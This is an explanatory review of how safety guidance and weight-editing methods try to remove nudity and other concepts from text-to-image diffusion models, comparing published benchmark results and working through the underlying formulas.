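| No guidance | – | – | – | – | – | 39% | 35% |
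| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% | 23% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% | 14% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% | 9% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% | 6% |
| Negative prompt instead | – | – | – | – | – | 18% | 12% |

The medium setting is the default in the software library that distributes the method, according to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*. The company has since deprecated the feature and no longer tests it, though it still runs.

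By these figures, the default setting does no better than an ordinary negative prompt containing the same terms. Schramowski and colleagues write that negative prompting "leads to worse mitigation", which is true when it is compared with the Strong and Max settings but not with Medium or Weak. The argument for Medium is that it changes the image less.

Max, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, behaves much like a negative prompt, as Schramowski and colleagues noticed when they compared the pictures. With a threshold of 1.0, nearly every element qualifies, so the method loses most of the selectivity that was meant to set it apart. If $\mu$ is 1 everywhere and momentum is ignored, the formula reduces to $\epsilon_\varnothing + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$, while a negative prompt gives $\epsilon_S + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S)$. Only the first term differs, and in the worked example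 the results are −1.4 and −1.0 respectively.

### What the I2P results measure

Schramowski and colleagues built I2P from Lexica, a website that collects Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the resulting images. They searched it for 26 words and phrases in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They took the prompts behind the top 250 images from each search and removed duplicates. Perspective API, an automatic scorer of abusive language, rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, the same share that Chen and colleagues reported.

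Lexica ranks pictures by their CLIP similarity to the search terms, so I2P consists of prompts whose pictures CLIP links to words such as "nudity" or "suffering". Stable Diffusion 1.4 also relies on CLIP. If people would find a picture harmful but CLIP doesn't connect it with any of the 26 terms, its prompt had little chance of being included in I2P. The test can therefore show whether a method suppresses what a model associates with a list of words, but it's poorly suited to finding harm that the words leave out.

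Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt at each setting. They counted an image as inappropriate if either of two automatic detectors flagged it. Q16 covers a broad range of offensive content, while NudeNet here counted only exposed genitals. At the strongest setting, the share of inappropriate images fell from 39% to 9%. It was highest for violent and shocking prompts, at 14% and 13%.

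The paper puts the judges' false-positive rate at about the share of images they still flag at the Max setting, and assumes that most of those images are harmless. If the judges wrongly flag 9% of harmless images and miss no harmful ones, the true share of harmful images would be about a third without guidance and close to zero at Max. That would be an excellent result, but it depends on an assumption about the judges, and the paper reports no human count of what the remaining flagged images showed. A perfect method and a fairly good one could both score around 9% on this test, so it can't distinguish between them.

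Some prompts do much worse than the average. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that for the worst of 25 prompts, 96% of images would be inappropriate without guidance and 60% with guidance at Max. They attribute much of this to false positives, which is plausible because choosing the worst of 25 prompts favors those the judges misjudged as well as those the model handled badly.

Schramowski and colleagues ran the same tests on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. Without guidance, its overall rate was 40%, no better than version 1.4, although its rate for sexual prompts was lower (29% against 35%). Safety guidance at Max reduced the overall rate to 10%. They nevertheless advise against removing every inappropriate image from the training data, since guidance can't steer a model away from nudity if the model has never learned what nudity looks like. Their method therefore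 conflicts with data filtering in principle, although the two worked well together on sexual content.

### "Japanese body"

Another experiment shows how the training data can give an innocent phrase a sexual meaning. Schramowski and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 50 countries with the prompt "<country> body". NudeNet detected explicit nudity in 35% of the images on average, and in over 75% for Japan. Someone searching the web for such a phrase might instead expect charts of average body sizes, lightly dressed people, or a flag.

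The pattern resembles one in the training data. Schramowski and colleagues looked up the 100 images closest to "japanese body", by CLIP similarity, in Stable Diffusion's training data. About 90% were explicitly nude, compared with an average of 22% over the 50 countries. They connect this with the sexualised portrayal of Asian women on the English-speaking internet. European, Asian and Oceanic countries led to more nudity than African or American ones.

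With safety guidance at Strong, the average nudity rate fell to 9.25% and Japan's fell to 12%. The gap between countries shrank considerably, but their ranking partly persisted, with a rank correlation of 0.52 between nudity rates with and without guidance. The unsafe text names nudity but not ethnicity, so the guidance reduces nudity across countries but leaves part of its association with ethnicity in place.

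The prompt, which Kim and colleagues later adopted, is a good test of unrequested nudity because the user asks for nothing sexual. It doesn't show whether a method distinguishes acceptable nudes from unacceptable ones, because NudeNet counts exposed genitals in both a Renaissance-style painting and a pornographic photograph.

### When a longer list protects less

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that adding more words when a single word is too narrow can backfire. They applied Safe Latent Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different unsafe texts and measured the percentage of harmful images from sexual and violent prompts.

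| Unsafe text | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On sexual prompts, the text "sexual content" alone nearly eliminated harmful images, but a longer text covering all the categories, including sexual content, left almost half the images harmful.

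Xiang and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between categories. Each category pushes the latent in its own direction, and some of these directions oppose one another, so they partly cancel when the categories share one text. When they split the combined direction into its parts, Xiang and colleagues found that the sexual component had lost much of its strength on sexual prompts. The supplement to *When Safety Collides* reports that the directions keep diverging across prompts and throughout generation.

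However, the effect is uneven. On violent prompts, the text with every category still cut harmful images from 52.8% to 13.6%, and steering away from unrelated categories also helped. Only one of the mismatched combinations above increased harmful images. Steering away from hate on sexual prompts raised them by about five percentage points. Schramowski and colleagues' list of twenty terms also substantially reduced sexual images on I2P, though the two tests can't be compared directly.

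Xiang and colleagues propose treating the categories separately. At each step, their program finds the category whose pull is closest in direction to the prompt's and applies safety guidance for that category alone. It repeats the check because the closest category can change as the picture develops. They report harmful rates up to 15.4% lower than those of existing methods.

The removal is incomplete here, which is evidence against long lists more than against using words at all. "Sexual content" is as vague as "nudity", and steering away from it worked very well when it was the only phrase used. But a harmful rate of 3.2% doesn't measure how much harmless nudity the guidance also removed. The rate would be just as low if the guidance had put clothes on every classical Venus.

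### One dial for an artist and a child

Schramowski and colleagues observe that a professional artist and a four-year-old have different needs, so they offer four strengths of safety guidance: Weak, Medium, Strong and Max. Weak usually removes superficial splashes of blood, but severe injuries need a stronger setting. Weak may also suppress nudity in clearly pornographic images but leave it in artistic ones, such as oil paintings. They write that an adult artist may find this entirely acceptable, but that it is a problem when a child uses the model. Medium might put a nude figure in a bikini, and Strong or Max might put it in something more like a dress.

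A single dial for guidance strength could work for these two people. The artist wants only the pornography removed, while the child's guardian wants the painted nude removed as well. If stronger guidance always removes pornography before painted nudes, each of them can choose a setting that suits them.

The dial stops working when two people want opposite things. A nurse may want accurate pictures for a guide to breast self-examination and have no use for erotic paintings, while a painter wants the reverse. No setting serves both of them, and a setting can serve one only if the model happens to suppress one kind of image much more than the other. Similarly, the Weak setting would separate Kim and colleagues' masterpiece from their overt illustration only if the model associated the illustration more strongly with the unsafe text. If the illustrator worked in a painterly style, the guidance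 might well allow both.

The strength setting also applies to everything on the list at once. A history teacher who wants blood in a battle scene but no nudity has to edit the list, because the Weak setting would let through more of both. That edit is easy because blood and nudity have different names. Blocking "nudity, except in art" is harder, because the method has no way to specify exceptions, and adding "art" to the unsafe text would steer the model away from art.

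It's also uncertain why Weak spares oil paintings. Perhaps the model links painted bodies less closely with the unsafe terms, which would resemble the distinction that people draw. Another explanation may be that Weak starts late, after fifteen steps, and has no momentum, which Schramowski and colleagues recommend for unwanted content that fills much of the picture. A reclining nude that takes up most of the canvas could survive for that reason, whether it's a painting or not. Someone would have to compare painted and photographic nudes of the same size and pose to decide between these explanations. The paper reports the oil paintings only as an observation, without figures.

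Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of the guidance would produce a model that generates mainly inappropriate images, and that others could use similar techniques for censorship. They ask anyone who uses the method to state openly what it suppresses.

### Whose sense of right and wrong?

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues refer to earlier research, some of it their own, which found that language models retain moral norms in line with the human sense of right and wrong. They set out to use the equivalent knowledge in an image generator, and describe their approach as relying on "the model's understanding of 'right' and 'wrong'". Kim and colleagues cite the paper for a claim closer to the opposite, that models' ethical judgement falls short of human standards, but the paper doesn't test that claim.

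That description probably credits the model with too much. People chose to put nudity, theft and cruelty on the list, and the model only associates those words with pictures. If safety guidance puts a dress on Botticelli's Venus, the model has recognised nudity correctly, and the fault lies with the list, which makes no exception for her. The model's own standard would be at fault if, for instance, it associated "obscene gestures" with a harmless greeting from another culture. The "<country> body" test comes nearest to finding such a fault, but it examines what the model draws when a prompt mentions a Japanese body, not which pictures it treats as obscene.

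Schramowski and colleagues concede that the model's representation of inappropriateness may reflect the attitudes of the social groups in the training data and may lack diversity. They also say that people differ on what is inappropriate and that their seven categories don't cover everything. These limitations give reason to suspect a gap between model and human standards, but the researchers don't measure its size or direction.

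The paper's human judgements concern image quality and fit to the caption, not harm. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared images made from a general set of prompts with and without safety guidance. One group judged quality and another judged fit to the caption. Workers rated the guided image better or equal in 62% to 64% of the quality judgements and about 60% of the caption judgements. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that people slightly prefer guided images, but these percentages include ties, so they don't establish a preference on their own. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard automatic estimate of how far generated images lie from real ones, worsened from 14.4 without guidance to 18.8 at Max.

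The workers never had to say whether a picture was harmful. To compare the model's judgements of harm with human ones, researchers would have to ask people to rate a varied set of nude, violent and disturbing images, then check whether safety guidance most alters the images that people object to most.

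## How do methods that change the model's weights erase a word?

Unlike safety guidance, weight editing changes the network before anyone uses it. Among the early methods, Forget-Me-Not trains the model to ignore the target word, Erased Stable Diffusion trains it to steer the picture away from what the word describes, and Unified Concept Editing gives the word the effect of another word or of an empty prompt.

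### Forget-Me-Not

*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang) trains the denoiser to push the cross-attention weights for the target words towards zero. The developer supplies a prompt such as "a photo of Elon Musk", the positions of the target words in it, and a few real or generated pictures of the target.

The training program adds noise to one of the pictures and runs the denoiser on it with the prompt. It collects the attention maps for the target words from 16 cross-attention layers and adjusts the network to reduce

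$$L = \sum_{i \in I} \lVert A_i \rVert^2$$

where $I$ contains the positions of the target words and $A_i$ the weights that all parts of the image assign to the word at position $i$. The developer doesn't name a replacement or any concepts to keep. Zhang's pseudocode repeats these steps "until Concept fades in oblivion", so the developer also has to decide when to stop.

The attention weights sum to one, so lowering them for "Elon Musk" raises them for the rest of the prompt, which acts as an unstated replacement. In Zhang's examples, the prompt then produced a different man in a similar pose and similar clothes. For "apple", Zhang used pictures of the fruit to show what to remove. Afterwards, one image showed a fruit resembling an orange and another showed Apple's company logo. The edit seems to have removed only the meaning shown in the pictures.

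### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues turned negative guidance into a training target. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of the concept. The aim is to make an image less probable the more strongly the original model links it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the original model, $\theta$ the edited one and $\eta$ the strength of the removal. In terms of noise estimates, the edited model should learn to produce

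$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the original model's estimate without a prompt, minus the word's effect on that estimate. The program keeps one copy of the model frozen and trains a second. At each of 1,000 steps, the second copy makes a partly finished picture of the concept, and the frozen copy estimates the noise in it with and without the word. The program combines these two estimates as in the right-hand side and moves the second copy's estimate towards the result. The developer doesn't have to collect any pictures, because the model generates all its own training examples.

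Suppose, as in the safety guidance example, that the original model's estimate is 0.10 without a prompt and 0.50 for "nudity". With $\eta = 1$, the edited model's estimate for "nudity" should be 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. Classifier-free guidance then amplifies the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt. At a strength of 7.5, the original model's combined estimate is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.40 = 3.1. If the estimate without a prompt stays at 0.10, the edited model's combined estimate is 0.10 − 7.5 × 0.40 = −2.9, so the word now pushes the picture away from nudity as strongly as it used to push towards it.

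The developer again specifies no replacement and no concepts to keep, so the content that appears instead depends on what lies in the opposite direction from the word.

### Unified Concept Editing, with a worked example

Unified Concept Editing (Gandikota et al., 2024) requires no training, because a formula gives the new weights directly. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the text embedding by one matrix to get the keys and by another to get the values. The method replaces these matrices and leaves the model's other weights unchanged.

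The developer supplies a list $E$ of targets, a destination for each target, and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, who built their own method on this one, give the objective as

$$\min_{W} \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W - W^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

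where $c_i$ is the embedding of a target and $c_i^*$ that of its destination. The first term gives each target the effect that its destination used to have. The second keeps the preserved concepts as they were, and the third discourages any change to the matrix. The solution is

$$W = W^{\text{old}}\left(\sum_{E} c_i^* c_i^T + \lambda_1 \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T + \lambda_2 I\right)\left(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \lambda_1 \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T + \lambda_2 I\right)^{-1}$$

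An example with two-dimensional embeddings shows what this does to words that are on neither list. Let the old matrix be the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose "nudity" is (1, 0), the developer sends it to (0, 0), and the concept to preserve, "body", is (0.6, 0.8). These positions are invented for illustration. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$, the formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

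This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 0) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) where it was, so it meets both of the developer's requests exactly. A near-synonym such as "undressed" might be at (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with "nudity". The matrix sends it to (0.45, 0.6), so it keeps three-quarters of its length and more than half of its component in the direction of "nudity".

The nudity component of "undressed" remains because "body" also points partly in the nudity direction, and the edit has to keep "body" intact. If the developer preserved nothing and used a very small $\lambda_2$, "undressed" would lose its nudity component and end up at about (0, 0.6), but "body" would also shrink to about (0, 0.8). Adding "undressed" to the targets doesn't help here, since a two-dimensional matrix that sends both target words to zero sends everything to zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions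 and therefore more room to separate words, but the same conflict arises wherever a word to erase and a word to keep overlap.

In practice, Gong and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1. In the example, those values would leave "nudity" at about (0.11, 0) and move "body" to (0.27, 0.8), so the edit would not fully satisfy either request.

Gong and colleagues showed that the edit leaves traces of the concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4. After the edit, the prompt "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures. They calculated a text embedding that would produce nearly the same keys and values through the new matrices as "nudity" had produced through the old ones. When given this embedding instead of a prompt, the edited model drew nudes again. Their own method repeatedly finds such an embedding and erases it, three times in the case of nudity.

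### Cross-attention or the other layers?

Unified Concept Editing changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the denoiser. Gandikota and colleagues tried Erased Stable Diffusion both on these layers and on the others. When they trained only the cross-attention layers to remove Van Gogh's style, the effect was mostly limited to prompts with his name. Training the other layers also removed aspects of his style from pictures in the manner of other artists.

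That wider effect is a fault when erasing a painter's style, but Gandikota and colleagues wanted it for nudity, because many prompts that lead to nude pictures don't mention nudity. They therefore recommend training the other layers to erase nudity.

Gong and colleagues' comparison on I2P partly supports this advice. They generated one image per prompt and counted body parts with NudeNet. The unedited model produced 214 exposed female breasts or genitals of either sex. Unified Concept Editing left 45, and Erased Stable Diffusion, applied to the layers outside cross-attention, left 20. But their own method left only 12, and it changes only cross-attention, so the location of the edit can't alone determine the result. Their headline totals are higher (646 for the unedited model and 186, 121 and 66 for the three methods) because NudeNet also counted feet, bellies and armpits.

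A change to the word "nudity" also affects prompts without that word, probably because it changes related words too. In the worked example, "undressed" lost part of its nudity component although nobody had listed it, and presumably many suggestive words do too.

### Rotating the weights

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that earlier editing methods fail because they add a correction to the weight matrix, which changes both the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment with the concept "cat", halving all the key and value weights made almost no difference to the pictures. Rotating every column of a layer together changed what the model drew for "cat", while rotating each column separately ruined the image quality. They conclude that the direction of the columns carries the meaning and that the angles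 between them matter for quality, although one concept is weak evidence for such a general claim.

Their method therefore multiplies the old matrix by an orthogonal matrix $P$, which can only rotate or reflect:

$$\min_{P^T P = I} \lVert P W C_1 - W C_* \rVert^2 + \lVert P W C_0 - W C_0 \rVert^2$$

The columns of $C_1$ are the targets, those of $C_*$ their replacements (called anchors) and those of $C_0$ the concepts to keep. This standard problem has an exact solution. To erase several targets at once, Sun and colleagues rotate the whole space that the targets span instead of matching each target to its own anchor. This reduces conflicts between targets. The concepts to keep include an average over a large collection of ordinary photo captions, so the developer doesn't have to list them all.

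A rotation can't shrink a vector to zero, so it always gives the target some other direction. It also keeps the angles between vectors the same. If "nudity" moves exactly onto its anchor, "undressed" ends up as close to the anchor as it used to be to "nudity", which should help with synonyms. But "body" keeps its angle to "nudity" too, so it can stay in place only if the anchor is as close to "body" as "nudity" was. This is a good reason to choose an anchor that resembles the target, as Sun and colleagues do.

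The table compares several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with its default settings. It shows how often automatic classifiers still recognised the erased subjects and the subjects that the methods should have left intact. The object figures are averages over ten everyday categories, such as cats and ships, erased one at a time.

| Method | Erased object | Other objects | 100 erased celebrities | 100 other celebrities |
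|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.0% | 96.7% | 51.5% | 49.2% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 18.2% | 86.8% | 18.8% | 24.2% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 13.5% | 98.4% | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 2.7% | 98.6% | 3.4% | 94.4% |

Forget-Me-Not barely removed the objects, although Zhang's pictures were convincing. Erased Stable Diffusion, which has no list of concepts to keep, did the most damage to related concepts. Unified Concept Editing was good at erasing single objects but bad at erasing a hundred people, possibly because each new target adds another conflict.

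Even the rotation involves a trade-off. When Sun and colleagues increased its strength by a third, the classifier recognised only 2.0% of the erased celebrities, but recognition of the others fell to 89.7%. Nudity was harder to remove than faces. On I2P, Orthogonal Concept Erasure reduced the rate of sexual images from 52% to 11%, compared with 24% for Unified Concept Editing. Adding rounds of erasure like those of Gong and colleagues lowered the rate to 5%.

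### Editing the text encoder

Two other methods from 2026 retrain the text encoder and leave the denoiser unchanged. The denoiser can still generate nudity, but the retrained encoder no longer encodes the request in a form that triggers it.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, call their method HiRM. It relies on earlier research which found that CLIP's text encoder stores visual attributes in the first of its layered blocks. Changing that block's output directly is crude, however. When Lee and colleagues pushed it towards random vectors, nudity on part of I2P fell from 25% to under 1%, but the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, dropped from 0.310 to 0.187 on ordinary prompts. HiRM therefore changes only the weights of the first block but judges the result at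 the last, where the encoder has combined the words into a whole:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - a\,\hat{r}_t \rVert^2$$

Here $h_t$ is the encoder's final output at position $t$ of a prompt containing the target, $\hat{r}_t$ is a random vector of length one, and $a$ is a scaling factor. A second version uses a meaningful destination instead of a random one, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the first version reduced the nudity rate on I2P from 17.8% to 1.0%, and the second reduced it to 0.7%. The CLIP score fell only from 0.315 to 0.304 and 0.306, respectively.

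Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, train the encoder on pairs of prompts. One prompt contains the concept, such as "topless woman in garden", and the other, the anchor, omits it, such as "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A small network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two kinds of prompt from the encoder's output. Training adjusts the encoder until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them, and penalises changes to the encoder's output for the anchor prompts. Training on 250 pairs takes about five seconds.

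Farashah and colleagues prove a bound on what this can achieve:

$$R_{\text{concept}} \leq R_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

$R_{\text{concept}}$ is the probability that a prompt with the concept produces a picture of it, $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the same probability for a safe prompt, and $d$ measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two kinds of prompt. If no classifier can separate them, prompts about nudity are no riskier than safe ones. But the proof assumes a function that labels every picture as showing the concept or not, and people disagree about how it should label a painted Venus.

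It is also hard to erase a single word because the encoder mixes information between words. In "a nude woman in a forest", the vectors for "woman" and "forest" also carry information about "nude". When Farashah and colleagues trained only on the words that named the concept, adversarial prompts (built to bring nudity back) succeeded 28% of the time. Training on every word reduced this to 1%.

Anyone with the model's files can undo a text-encoder edit by putting the original encoder back, since the denoiser hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues intend their method for models that a provider or platform controls. Farashah and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who modify the weights. For an openly released model, these edits may therefore offer little more protection than a filter that users can switch off.

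### Results on Flux

Most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but all three studies from 2026 also tested FLUX.1-dev, a predecessor of FLUX.2 dev. FLUX.1-dev has no separate cross-attention layers, so Sun and colleagues edited some of its embedding layers instead. Its two text encoders are CLIP, which condenses the prompt into a single vector, and the larger T5, which produces a vector for each word. HiRM replaces only CLIP, while TEA replaces both with encoders that Farashah and colleagues had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

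The table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity before and after editing. Ring-A-Bell is a set of adversarial prompts.

| Method | Study | Ring-A-Bell | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | Sun and colleagues | 93% → 56% | 44% → 30% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Sun and colleagues | 93% → 61% | 44% → 23% |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | Sun and colleagues | 93% → 43% | 44% → 23% |
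| Unified Concept Editing | Lee and colleagues | 88% → 65% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Lee and colleagues | 88% → 41% | 4.5% → 2.9% |
| Concept Ablation | Lee and colleagues | 88% → 12% | 4.5% → 1.8% |
| HiRM (random version) | Lee and colleagues | 88% → 38% | 4.5% → 3.2% |
| TEA | Farashah and colleagues | 72% → 48% | – |

Only comparisons within a study mean much, because the studies clearly measured different things under the same names. The unedited model scored 44% on I2P in one study and 4.5% in another, and even the ranking of Unified Concept Editing and Erased Stable Diffusion on Ring-A-Bell differs between them.

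All the newer methods did much worse on Flux than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where each had a Ring-A-Bell rate of at most 5%. HiRM's small effect on I2P is unsurprising because T5 still passes the whole prompt to the image generator. The best result in Lee and colleagues' comparison came from Concept Ablation, an older method that trains the model to treat the target as a more general category. HiRM worked better when combined with EraseAnything, a method made for Flux that changes the generator itself. Together they reduced the Ring-A-Bell rate to 3%.

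TEA's 48% probably overstates how much nudity remained. Farashah and colleagues found clothed people among the flagged images, and the rate measured with a vision-language model was 16%, down from 47% before the edit.

### Replace it with what?

Kim and colleagues use a red apple to explain the problem of choosing a replacement. If a developer removes the apple's redness, a green apple is an obvious substitute, but if the developer removes "red" without any object, it's unclear what should remain. They argue that nudity, violence and particular artists raise the same difficulty. For artists, replacing a name such as "Van Gogh" with "painting" is at least workable. Lee and colleagues use that replacement but call the choice for nudity "inherently ambiguous". They consider nudity more abstract than a style or an object because it often emerges from a combination of cues, such as posture and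 the amount of exposed skin.

An image of a clothed woman is a sensible replacement for a pornographic photograph, but not for a Renaissance Venus or a picture in a guide to breast self-examination. Any single replacement for "nudity" applies to all three.

Gong and colleagues' version of Unified Concept Editing maps "nudity" to the embedding of an empty prompt, and Kim and colleagues' Safe self-Distillation Diffusion trains the model to respond to the target as if it had no prompt. Neither method avoids the choice of a replacement, because a model draws something for an empty prompt too, as the landscapes showed. In a longer prompt, the remaining words shape the image, and they may also lead to harmful content. At best, the edit would turn "nude Japanese body" into "Japanese body", which usually produced explicit nudity in Schramowski and colleagues' test.

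Empty replacements also performed slightly worse in tests by Sun and colleagues. After they erased 100 celebrities, the classifier still recognised 4.3% of them when the replacement was empty and 3.4% when it was "celebrity". Other celebrities remained recognisable in 91.6% of pictures with the empty replacement and 94.4% with "celebrity". Oddly, the replacement "car" preserved them better than either, at 94.7%. These differences are small, and the tests covered only objects and celebrities, for which suitable replacements are easy to find.

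For nudity, HiRM's second version makes its replacement by subtracting the concept from the prompt's embedding. Lee and colleagues represent nudity as the difference between the embeddings of phrases such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment". Farashah and colleagues say their anchors only mark the safe side of a boundary and don't replace the concept. To test this, they deleted the words for nudity from each prompt without adding clothes, and the average success rate of adversarial prompts rose only from 1.1% to 2.5%. They suspect that some of the shortened prompts, such as "a woman taking a bath", still suggested nudity.

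All three methods from 2026 still define the target entirely in text. Only Forget-Me-Not, an older method, also uses pictures. HiRM defines nudity with a list of nine terms, including "bare" and "exposed". Lee and colleagues train it without any concepts to keep, so nothing explicitly protects harmless images of bare trees or exposed brick.

TEA's full sentences could express more than a word can, because they include a setting and a medium. A developer could put nude statues and medical drawings among the safe prompts and see whether the encoder learns the distinction. Farashah and colleagues instead had a language model write the pairs and exclude nudity from every safe (anchor) prompt. Their examples of what to erase include a nude ballet dancer and a pregnant woman posing nude, and their adversarial test prompts include an artist's sketch of a woman sunbathing topless. They count an attack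 as successful if NudeNet detects nudity in the resulting picture.

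## Why does removing a word take away both too little and too much?

A removal method can leave the unwanted concept in place and still damage pictures of other things. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) compares several ways of removing the cartoon dog Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With Safe Latent Diffusion, the pictures' CLIP score for "Snoopy" fell only from 28.5 to 27.8. Yet pictures of other subjects also changed, with an FID from the original model's pictures of 48 for Mickey Mouse and 42 for dogs.

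"Snoopy" refers to one specific character, so vague wording can't explain why removing the name takes away both too little and too much. Removing "nudity" has the same problems and some of its own, because people can describe nudity in many ways, models also generate it unprompted, and the word covers images that many people would want to keep.

### Many wordings for one picture

In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) argue that a single keyword works badly to remove nudity, partly because there are many indirect ways to describe a naked body but only a few ways to ask for, say, a cassette player. They also used CLIP to measure how similar the names of body parts are to "nudity" and to neutral terms such as "a photo".

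| Body part | "Nudity" | "A photo" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttocks | 0.649 | 0.501 | 0.148 |
| Female breast | 0.656 | 0.517 | 0.139 |
| Armpits | 0.614 | 0.477 | 0.137 |
| Female genitalia | 0.662 | 0.536 | 0.126 |
| Male breast | 0.616 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| Male genitalia | 0.618 | 0.511 | 0.107 |
| Belly | 0.601 | 0.514 | 0.087 |
| Feet | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.065 |

"Nudity" is closest to female genitalia and breasts, but male genitalia score only 0.006 higher than feet. Small gaps may matter here, since even "a photo" scores around 0.5 with every body part. The last column makes a rough correction by subtracting the score for "a photo". Armpits then score almost the same as female breasts and higher than the genitalia of either sex. A method that suppresses whatever is close to "nudity" therefore has no obvious cutoff that separates the parts people cover at a swimming pool from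 the parts they don't. However, these scores measure similarity between words, and they don't by themselves determine what an edited model will draw.

Erasing a general word may not erase its subtypes. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "car" left "red car" intact. Erasing the subtypes one after another worked better than erasing them all at once or erasing only the general word. This method requires listing every subtype, which is feasible for cars but not for nude pictures.

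*Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general concepts are harder to remove than specific ones. The benchmark covers two general categories (harm and nudity) and four specific ones (celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles). Of the ten removal methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, some removed almost all of the specific concepts, but none removed both harm and nudity as thoroughly. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because a developer can give a method only a limited number of words, while the vocabulary for harm and nudity is almost unlimited.

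Harm, the broader of the two general categories, also seems harder to remove than nudity. After Erased Stable Diffusion, 64% of the harmful images remained but only 18% of the nude ones. After Unified Concept Editing, 78% and 15% remained. (The paper labels these figures as percentages removed, but its text reports that Erased Stable Diffusion left around 55% of images harmful, which fits only if they are percentages remaining.) "Harm" in this benchmark includes suicide, hate, humiliation and blood, which have little in common visually. Part of the difference may come from the classifiers, though, because Ren and colleagues used NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for harm, and Q16 flags a much wider range of content.

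More recent methods haven't solved the problem of indirect wording. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark, tested five of them and found that none fully removed a concept. "Erased" concepts often came back when a prompt described them without naming them.

### Pictures that nobody asked for

Text-to-image models sometimes produce unwanted content that the prompt doesn't mention. Liu, Chen and colleagues call such content "implicit concepts" in *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models*. Their simplest example is the watermark, which appeared in 11% of the images that Stable Diffusion made from a set of prompts that didn't mention watermarks.

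Asking for a watermark made no detectable difference either. Over 1,000 samples, the correlation between the word "watermark" in the prompt and a watermark in the picture was −0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When a watermark did appear, the cross-attention for "watermark" fell elsewhere in the picture. Liu and colleagues suspect that many training images have watermarks that their captions don't mention, so the model learned to draw watermarks without learning what they are called. In that case, safety guidance and weight editing can't work, because both rely on the word to find the content.

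One remedy is to teach the model the word first. A detector finds the watermark in each training image, and the program adds "watermark" and its location to the caption. After training on these captions, the model can use the same text as a negative prompt. What counts as a watermark then depends on what the detector flags rather than on the word's usual meaning.

Liu and colleagues put unsafe content in the same class as watermarks, but nudity differs from watermarks because a model asked for nudity usually draws it. In *EIUP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a model compute cross-attention for the word "nude" while it was drawing from prompts that didn't contain the word. In their examples, the attention settled on the naked parts of the picture, so the model did link the word to what it was drawing. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the link holds.

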